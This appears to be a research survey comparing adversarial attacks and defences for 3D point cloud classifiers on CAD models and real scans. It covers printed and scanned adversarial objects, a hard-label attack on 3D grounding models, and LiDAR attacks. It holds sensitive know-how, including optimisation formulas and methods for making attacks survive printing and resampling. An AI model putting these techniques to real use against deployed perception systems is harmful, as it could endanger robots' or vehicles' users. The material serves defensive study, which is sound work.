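After the correction, the advantage on scans disappears for CFG and CoSA, shrinks for AOF and PF-Attack, and remains large for KNN and AdvPC. The correction is probably too strong on scans, because 3D-Adv fools DGCNN on some of them even without a defence. It is meant to show how much the comparison depends on each defended classifier's accuracy on unaltered scans, which the paper does not report.

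Jung and colleagues do report accuracy on unaltered objects, and the next table gives their figures in per cent. IF-Defense rebuilds each object's surface with a network trained on clean shapes and moves the points onto it.

| Defence | PointNet, CAD | PointNet, scans | PointNet++, CAD | PointNet++, scans | DGCNN, CAD | DGCNN, scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 86.5 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
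| Random removal | 86.1 | 78.3 | 87.4 | 85.5 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Outlier removal | 86.3 | 79.7 | 88.1 | 85.3 | 87.5 | 86.7 |
| DUP-Net | 85.5 | 79.1 | 88.0 | 86.2 | 54.2 | 77.2 |
| IF-Defense | 84.8 | 43.3 | 86.8 | 46.6 | 86.9 | 53.2 |
| Adversarial training | 85.9 | 79.3 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 88.8 | 87.3 |
| APC | 86.6 | 80.6 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 87.4 | 87.8 |

Outlier removal lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points on scans and 2.6 on CAD models. This loss is too small to explain a large gap between the datasets, at least on OBJ_ONLY. The loss may be larger on variants with background and cropped objects, where points are probably less evenly spaced.

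DGCNN loses more accuracy under defences that change the number of points, perhaps because its graph then links different neighbours. DUP-Net lowers DGCNN's accuracy to 54.2% on CAD models but only to 77.2% on scans. Similar damage could explain why all ten attacks in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* did better on CAD models after DUP-Net. The damage evidently depends on the implementation, since Tang, Liu and colleagues report a 3D-Adv success rate of only 12.7% against DGCNN with DUP-Net on CAD models.

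IF-Defense is the clearest example of a defence that works on CAD models but fails on scans. With it, PointNet correctly labels only 43.3% of unaltered scans and an average of 42.2% under seven different attacks. Counting every mislabelled object as a successful attack would give a success rate of about 58%, although the attacks lower accuracy by only about one point. The network that rebuilds the surfaces probably relies on their being complete and distorts objects scanned from only one side.

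Ji and colleagues' 2023 benchmark used only ModelNet40, so it could not reveal this problem. They tested eight classifiers against eleven attacks, generated using a separately trained PointNet. Average accuracy was 67.1% without a defence, 75.2% with outlier removal and 78.4% with IF-Defense. Hybrid training, which is adversarial training with several types of attack, reached 79.4%. Combining outlier removal, the rebuilding network from IF-Defense and hybrid training gave the best result, 83.45%. On scans, the rebuilding step might well cancel out the benefit of the other two.

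Even on CAD models, Ji and colleagues found that defences sometimes lowered accuracy. After an attack that deleted 200 points, DGCNN's accuracy was 73.1% without a defence and 66.9% with outlier removal, which deletes still more points.

### What attacks cost after allowing for clean errors

Jung and colleagues ran seven attacks on both datasets, so their results allow a fairer comparison. The next table shows the average drop in each defended classifier's accuracy under these attacks, as a percentage of its accuracy on unaltered objects with the same defence.

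| Classifier | Outlier removal, CAD | Outlier removal, scans | Adversarial training, CAD | Adversarial training, scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 16.8 | 12.9 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| PointNet++ | 10.5 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| DGCNN | 12.0 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 9.2 |

After outlier removal, the attacks on average reduce the accuracy of all three classifiers less on scans than on CAD models. After adversarial training, the reductions are nearly the same. These results contradict the two papers that found attacks much more successful on scans, and the choice of attacks explains only part of the disagreement. The average includes several weak attacks that outlier removal stops almost completely, but the results also conflict for AdvPC alone. Jung and colleagues find that, after outlier removal, AdvPC reduces PointNet's accuracy by 48% on CAD models and 42% on scans. Tang, Liu and colleagues report success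 rates of 36.8% on CAD models and 63.4% on scans for the same attack and classifier.

The two groups used different variants of ScanObjectNN. Both results could be correct if attacks survive defences better only when the scans include background and cropping errors. Running the same attacks on OBJ_ONLY and PB_T50_RS, and reporting clean accuracy for each, would show whether this is so.

These adversarial training results also provide little evidence of how well the retrained classifier would withstand an attacker who can use its gradients. In the experiment from *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* mentioned earlier, such an attack left PointNet 16.8% accurate on scans. When the maximum was replaced with each of six other ways of combining the points' features, accuracy under attack ranged from 8.2% to 20.1%. The paper cautions that even people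 cannot recognise some of the clean scans, so no defence could eliminate all of the errors.

### APC, a network that moves the points back

APC, short for Adversarial Point Counterattack, is a small network that corrects a point cloud before an unchanged classifier receives it. Outlier removal comes first. APC then computes features for each remaining point from its position and those of its nearest neighbours. The largest value of each feature across the cloud gives a summary of the whole shape. From the local features and this summary, APC calculates a displacement for every point:

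corrected cloud = altered cloud + correction

If an attack has lifted a point on a table top by 0.05 and APC's correction lowers it by 0.04, the point ends up 0.01 above the surface. Jung and colleagues trained APC on pairs of clean and altered clouds by minimising this loss:

L = L_ce + α · L_geo + β · L_sem

L_ce is the usual classification loss. L_geo is the Chamfer distance from the corrected cloud to the clean one, and L_sem is the mean squared difference between the classifier's features for the two clouds. The classifier's weights stay fixed. L_geo and L_sem help only a little. With PointNet, they raise average accuracy under attack from 83.6% to 84.7% on CAD models and from 74.5% to 76.1% on scans.

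Training on several types of attack matters more, at least on CAD models. Going from one type to three, with the same total amount of training data, raised average accuracy under attack from 75.5% to 84.7% on CAD models and from 73.5% to 76.1% on scans. The finished network has 0.2 million parameters and takes 0.002 seconds per object, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense.

The tests covered eleven attacks on ModelNet40 but only seven on scans, because the other four need surface directions that ScanObjectNN does not provide. The next table gives average accuracy under attack, in per cent.

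| Classifier | No defence, CAD | No defence, scans | Hybrid training, CAD | Hybrid training, scans | APC, CAD | APC, scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 6.0 | 9.4 | 80.1 | 70.3 | 84.7 | 76.1 |
| PointNet++ | 41.4 | 43.7 | 83.3 | 75.8 | 84.9 | 82.9 |
| DGCNN | 14.6 | 17.4 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 83.4 | 81.9 |

APC has the highest average of the defences compared on both datasets, and it barely reduces accuracy on clean scans. It works somewhat less well against attacks on scans than on CAD models. On the seven shared attacks, the loss relative to clean accuracy is 2.1% on CAD models and 5.6% on scans for PointNet, 3.3% and 4.1% for PointNet++, and 4.2% and 6.8% for DGCNN. The training attacks also differed between the datasets, so the type of data may not be the only cause of this gap.

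APC remains weak against attacks that delete points. It can move neighbouring points into a gap but cannot add new ones. When an attack deletes points from scans, PointNet with APC is 59.9% accurate, compared with 64.7% after hybrid training. On CAD models, accuracy with APC is 79.4% against the same kind of attack.

Jung and colleagues also tested APC in front of classifiers it had not been trained with. On scans, PointNet++ had an accuracy under attack of 81.6% with an APC trained with PointNet, close to the 82.9% with an APC trained with PointNet++ itself. For DGCNN, the corresponding figures were 80.2% and 81.9%. On CAD models, Jung and colleagues claim that APC consistently beats the older defences in this test, but IF-Defense did better for PointNet, with an accuracy of 80.6% compared with 77.2% for an APC trained with either of the other two classifiers.

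The attacks in these transfer tests target only the classifier. APC is a differentiable network, so an attacker with a copy of it could calculate gradients through APC and the classifier together and search for a displacement that still fools the classifier after correction.

The researchers trained a separate APC for each dataset and report no test of a CAD-trained APC on scans. Such a test would be useful to anyone with many CAD models but few labelled scans. IF-Defense gives some reason to doubt that a CAD-trained APC would work on scans, because a network trained on complete surfaces may try to repair the holes and noise in an ordinary scan. APC takes only a list of coordinates as input, so the test would need no new method. It should start with unaltered scans.

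## Attacks on manufactured objects that are then scanned

The attacks described so far edit a point cloud after the scan. An attacker who cannot reach the data has to alter the object itself, and the scanner then determines which points the classifier receives. Three early studies 3D-printed altered CAD models and scanned the prints, and roughly 70% to 80% of the prints still fooled the classifier. These rates are weak evidence about attacks on scans of real rooms, because all three studies attacked classifiers trained on CAD models, and one printed only objects that had already passed a digital test.

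### From points to a printed object and back

A printer needs a closed surface, so the attacker first turns the altered points into a mesh, a surface made of triangles. Tsai and colleagues used an algorithm that fits a closed surface to the points and their normals, the directions the surface faces. A shifted point has no known normal, so they gave it the average normal of the nearest original points. They then deleted every separate fragment with fewer than 1,024 triangles.

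This step removes most isolated points, on which many attacks depend. In *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, Wen, Lin and colleagues used a filter to delete the most isolated 1% of points from altered clouds. The filter reduced the success rate of the original attack by Xiang and colleagues on PointNet from 100% to 1.4%. The success rate fell to 23.8% for the KNN attack and to 83.5% for GeoA3, which the paper introduced.

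Meshing also adds errors. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (2021) shows a vase on which the small shifts made by KNN and GeoA3 became large bumps in the reconstructed mesh. The bumps were barely printable, and new points sampled from the mesh no longer fooled the classifier. The paper's own method, Mesh Attack, avoids reconstruction by directly moving the corners of the mesh's triangles.

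Printing then limits the detail, because the printer cannot reproduce anything finer than its resolution. On a printed chair with a radius of 5 cm, a displacement of 0.02 in normalised units is 1 mm. The scanner records only the surfaces in its view. Tsai and colleagues lost most of the points on complex objects and could not fully capture the insides of bowls and cups.

Finally, the classifier receives a new set of points. Tsai and colleagues measured the effect of this step separately, without printing anything. They took 120 ModelNet40 objects from six classes and altered each one three times, aiming once each for any wrong label, the runner-up label and a random label. They meshed the results and sampled each mesh in two ways. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against a PointNet++ that takes 1,024 points, averaged over the six classes.

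| Attacker's goal | Altered cloud | Mesh, points closest to the altered ones | Mesh, random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| any wrong label | 99.9 | 95.3 | 50.2 |
| the runner-up label | 97.2 | 92.1 | 46.8 |
| a random label | 71.7 | 60.8 | 6.8 |

Meshing alone lowered the attack's success rate by 5 to 11 percentage points, and random sampling lowered it by another 45 to 54. The attack used a different random subset of points at every step to limit this drop, but it evidently still relied on points in particular places. Real scanning is closer to random sampling, because the attacker cannot choose where the scanner's measurements fall. The losses also varied by class. When points were sampled randomly and any wrong label counted as a success, the attack still worked on 92.5% of bottles and 89.4% of aeroplanes, but on only 18.1% of cars and 15.6% of monitors.

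### Ten printed objects against PointNet++

Tsai and colleagues printed ten altered objects and scanned them with an EinScan-SE, a desktop scanner. They sampled 50,000 points from each scanned mesh and gave random subsets to the PointNet++ model they had attacked, which was 89.6% accurate on the ModelNet40 test set. Seven of the ten objects fooled it. With so few objects, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The researchers do not report how they chose the ten objects.

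They also tested defences on the seven successes. After outlier removal, the scans still fooled the network 80.5% of the time. The noise-based detector from *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* missed five of the seven at a 5% false alarm rate and three at 10%.

### GeoA3 and its human ratings

Wen and colleagues wanted altered surfaces to stay as smooth as the originals. GeoA3 therefore penalises the Chamfer distance, a tenth of the Hausdorff distance, and any change in local curvature. To estimate the curvature at a point p, it compares the directions to the k nearest neighbours q with the surface normal n:

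κ(p) = (1/k) · Σ over q of |⟨(q − p)/‖q − p‖, n⟩|

On a flat table top, every neighbour lies at a right angle to the normal, so κ is 0. If every neighbour lies 30° above or below the tangent plane, κ is 0.5.

For printing, they used a variant that also discourages points from clumping together. Otherwise, an attack can succeed by choosing an unusual set of points on the original surface, and a new scan would undo the attack. Like CFG, the variant moves points only perpendicular to the surface, so the attack has to change the shape.

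The variant still lost most of its effect before printing. Wen and colleagues altered all the ModelNet40 test objects that the classifiers had labelled correctly, aiming for a random wrong label. After meshing and resampling, the attack succeeded on 19.7% of objects against PointNet, 11.2% against PointNet++ and 8.2% against DGCNN. The KNN attack succeeded on 14.8%, 6.2% and 4.2%, respectively.

The researchers chose 15 objects that had fooled PointNet even after meshing and resampling, printed them in resin and scanned them. Eleven of the 15 (73%) still fooled PointNet. That rate excludes objects that failed after meshing and resampling. If the 15 were typical of the successes, and none of the excluded objects would have worked once printed, the rate for all objects would be about 14%.

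The human ratings were of pictures of point clouds, not of printed objects, on which errors from meshing would also be visible. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 128 people saw an original point cloud and two altered ones, one made by GeoA3 and the other by the attack of Xiang and colleagues, which leaves many stray points. In 82.1% of 1,500 trials, they chose GeoA3's as the one that looked more like the original. This shows that GeoA3 is less conspicuous than the other attack, but the participants did not judge whether a cloud looked tampered with.

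### The ε-isometric attack

The attack in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) lost far less of its effect. The method, ε-ISO, alters a mesh from the start and samples new points from it during the optimisation, so the result cannot depend on one particular set of points. ε-ISO is meant to bend a surface without stretching it much. Two surfaces are isometric if every curve on one has the same length on the other, and ε-isometric if the lengths differ only slightly.

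Comparing all possible curves would be impractical, so the attack limits changes in Gaussian curvature instead. At a corner v of the mesh, this is

K(v) = (2π − Σ θ_i) / A(v)

The θ_i are the angles at v of the triangles that meet there, and A(v) is the area around v. Six angles of 60° add up to 360°, or 2π, so the surface is flat and K is 0. At the corner of a cube, three right angles leave a gap of 90°, so K is positive.

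Miao and colleagues present a theorem that similar curvature makes two surfaces ε-isometric, but the guarantee is weak because their definition allows an unspecified constant factor in the lengths. For example, a flat table top stretched to twice its length still has zero curvature. The attack also has penalties on edge lengths and on corners that lie far from the centre of their neighbours, which probably help limit the distortion.

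The attack also prepares for changes such as rotation. A common method, EOT, minimises the average loss over random transformations. An alteration that works at nine angles out of ten then looks nearly finished, although it fails at the tenth. Miao and colleagues' MaxOT searches for the transformations that harm the attack most and optimises against those:

minimise over M: max over T* of the average over t in T* of L(t(S(M)), y*) + β · R(M)

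M is the altered mesh, S samples points from it, T* is a small set of transformations, y* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and R combines the penalties on the shape. MaxOT searches for several bad transformations because a search for only the worst one can get stuck.

In a test without printing, ε-ISO fooled PointNet on 98.5% of ModelNet40 objects after resampling, compared with 88.1% for Mesh Attack. The comparison also lists 14.78% for KNN and 19.65% for GeoA3, the same figures that Wen and colleagues published. Another test in the paper, also without a defence, gives 32.2% for KNN and 40.9% for GeoA3, so the size of ε-ISO's lead depends on the settings, but the ranking stays the same.

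For the physical test, the researchers printed 50 randomly chosen objects altered with MaxOT, along with the EOT versions of the same objects. The next table compares the three studies. The rates before printing cover each study's digital test, not just the printed objects.

| Attack | Objects printed | Scanner | Classifier | Success before printing | Success after scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
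| KNN (Tsai and colleagues) | 10 | EinScan-SE | PointNet++ | 6.8–50.2%, depending on the goal | 7 of 10 |
| GeoA3 variant (Wen and colleagues) | 15, all successful before printing | not named | PointNet | 19.7% | 11 of 15 |
| ε-ISO with EOT (Miao and colleagues) | 50 | EinScan-SE | PointNet | 76.2% | 72.4% |
| ε-ISO with MaxOT (Miao and colleagues) | 50 | EinScan-SE | PointNet | 82.5% | 80.1% |

Printing and scanning lowered ε-ISO's success rate by only two to four percentage points. The older attacks lost most of their effectiveness earlier, during meshing and resampling. After scanning, MaxOT succeeded 80.12% of the time and EOT 72.36%, a difference of about four objects out of 50, which could be due to chance. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of objects, so they may be averages over several samples from each scan.

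More recent attacks are designed to survive resampling too. In *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2025) enclose the object in a coarse mesh called a cage and move the cage's corners. The position of each point on the object is a weighted average of the corners' positions, so if a corner with a weight of 0.5 rises by 0.1, the point rises by 0.05. The whole surface deforms smoothly, so a new set of points sampled from it still includes the alteration. The researchers meshed, printed and rescanned some of the altered objects.

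The SCP attack by Tang, Hao and colleagues moves only a few points. They printed the altered region as a patch, attached it to a printed copy of the unaltered object, and report that a scan of the patched object was misclassified. An attacker who can touch an object but not replace it could use such a patch.

### How a scanned print differs from a ScanObjectNN object

A scanned print, unlike a CAD model, has real sensor noise and some missing surfaces. But the scanner records one small object at close range, with no desk in front of it or wall behind it. ScanObjectNN takes its objects from reconstructions of whole rooms, and its harder variants also cut pieces off them. A printed chair with a slightly altered back would be a much harder test if the back stood against a wall.

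The classifiers also differ. Each of the three studies tested its scans on the CAD-trained network it had attacked, so it measured only physical transfer.

A CAD-trained network may also mislabel some prints without any attack, as it does with ordinary scans. None of the three studies appears to report how often this happened. This matters most if any wrong label counts as a success. An accidental error rarely produces the label that a targeted attack is meant to produce, so the results for ε-ISO are probably more reliable in this respect.

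To match ScanObjectNN more closely, researchers could print a full-size adversarial object, place it in a furnished room, record the room with a depth camera, cut the object out of the reconstruction and give it to a classifier trained on scans. An unaltered print of the same object, in the same spot, would be the control. No published study appears to have done this.

### A hard-label attack on indoor scenes

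Liu and Hu (2025), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, used real room scans but inserted the adversarial object digitally. They attacked models that take a description, such as "the red chair in the middle of the room", and return a box around the matching object. The attack is "hard-label", meaning that the attacker sees only this box and has no access to scores, gradients or training data. The attacker can query the model repeatedly and has about 200 scenes to work with.

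The attack takes an object from ScanObjectNN, such as a bag or a bin, shrinks it, and adjusts its point density to match the room. It finds flat surfaces in the scene and places this object on the one nearest to the described object. The goal is a single altered object that the model will put its box around in any room.

Without gradients, the attacker has to estimate which changes help. The attack adds small random displacements δ_i to the object and queries the model for each one. The outcome φ_i is 1 if the model's box overlaps the inserted object enough, and −1 otherwise. The overlap is the shared volume divided by the total volume of the two boxes, and it has to exceed 0.6. The estimated direction is

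g = average over i of (φ_i − φ̄) · δ_i

where φ̄ is the average outcome. Suppose four displacements of one coordinate are +0.02, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.02, and only the positive ones succeed. The average outcome is 0 and g is 0.015, so the attack increases that coordinate. It takes 50 such steps with 100 queries each. If it tries every displacement in all 200 scenes, that makes a million queries, which a service could notice or block.

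Liu and Hu tested seven models on the ScanRefer, Nr3D and Sr3D datasets. The rooms in these datasets come from ScanNet, one of the two collections used to build ScanObjectNN. A model's answer counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least 0.25. On ScanRefer, accuracy fell from 54–86% to 13–21% for objects that were the only one of their kind in the room, and from 21–49% to 6–15% when the room contained several of the same kind.

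The placement of the inserted object made little difference. For EDA, one of the seven models, accuracy over all ScanRefer descriptions was 16.0% with the object near its target and 18.4% with it on a random surface far away, according to the supplement to *Seeing is Not Believing* (2025). Fine-tuning the model as a defence raised accuracy to 34.6%, while deleting random points hardly helped.

Against SceneVerse, a newer model, inserting objects from Objaverse, a large library of 3D models, worked about as well as inserting scanned objects from ScanObjectNN. Accuracy on ScanRefer fell from 48.1% to 15.9% with an Objaverse object and to 15.4% with a scanned one. This suggests that the inserted object need not begin as a scan. It is not cross-dataset transfer, because the attacker queried the target model itself.

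The drop in accuracy does not measure how often the model chose the inserted object, which was the attacker's aim. It also combines the effect of altering the object with the effect of adding any object. The alteration clearly contributes, since an object optimised on 100 scenes instead of 200 left EDA's accuracy at 26.2%. Inserting an unaltered bag would measure the effect of adding an object, but Liu and Hu do not report that test. The object also did not go through meshing, printing and scanning, where KNN and GeoA3 lost most of their effect.

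### What the attacker has to control

| Attacker's position | Access needed | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a stored scan | the data between the sensor and the classifier | the position of every point |
| Interferes with the sensor | the space around the sensor or the object during the scan | some of the measurements, imprecisely |
| Places an object | the room before the scan | the shape of one object, but not the points sampled from it |

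Nearly all the success rates on ScanObjectNN, including those that Pang and colleagues report, depend on the attacker being able to edit the scan. An attacker could do this by breaking into a robot's software or tampering with a shared database. But someone with that much access might not need a subtle alteration, and could replace the scan of a chair with one of something else. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024), a paper on indoor robots that navigate by camera, points out that attackers usually have no control over the robot's camera.

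Most work on interference with sensors concerns self-driving cars, which use laser scanners called LiDAR. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes an earlier physical laser attack on LiDAR-based detectors. In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated water mist and smoke around a vehicle, which made detectors miss it. An attacker can release smoke without touching the car or its software, but has less control than in the attacks on ModelNet40, which set the exact position of each point.

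An attacker can place an object in a scene without access to the sensor. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) describes the altered scan as P′ = G(P, M, t), where P is the original scan, M is the attacker's mesh, t is the mesh's position and orientation, and G is the process that adds the mesh to the scan. The attacker chooses M, which must be physically possible and work across many scenes. In the attacks on stored scans, the attacker chooses P′ directly.

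An attack that cannot control individual points is not necessarily weaker. In a driving simulator, *OBJVanish* (2025) compared direct changes to LiDAR points with objects designed from text prompts, such as a person carrying something. The direct changes, made with AdvPC and another gradient method, succeeded 62.9% to 64.2% of the time, while the designed objects succeeded 94.6% of the time. The comparison is uneven because a designed object can differ from an ordinary pedestrian far more than a small perturbation allows.

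An attacker can also place an object next to the target without altering the target itself, as Liu and Hu did. *The Meeseeks Mesh* (2025) uses such objects against camera-based driving systems, making detectors miss nearby vehicles from various positions and distances. Indoors, adding an object would be cheaper than replacing a sofa with an altered copy. It would affect a classifier that receives one object at a time only if the added object fell inside the target's bounding box, as a bag on a chair might.

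Anything an attacker places in a room has to work from wherever the camera is. *AdvScene* (2026) tests this for printed image patches by inserting a fixed patch into a reconstruction of a real scene and rendering it from different viewpoints and distances. A similar test for altered shapes would also simulate the depth camera's noise and blind spots, and would cost much less than printing furniture.
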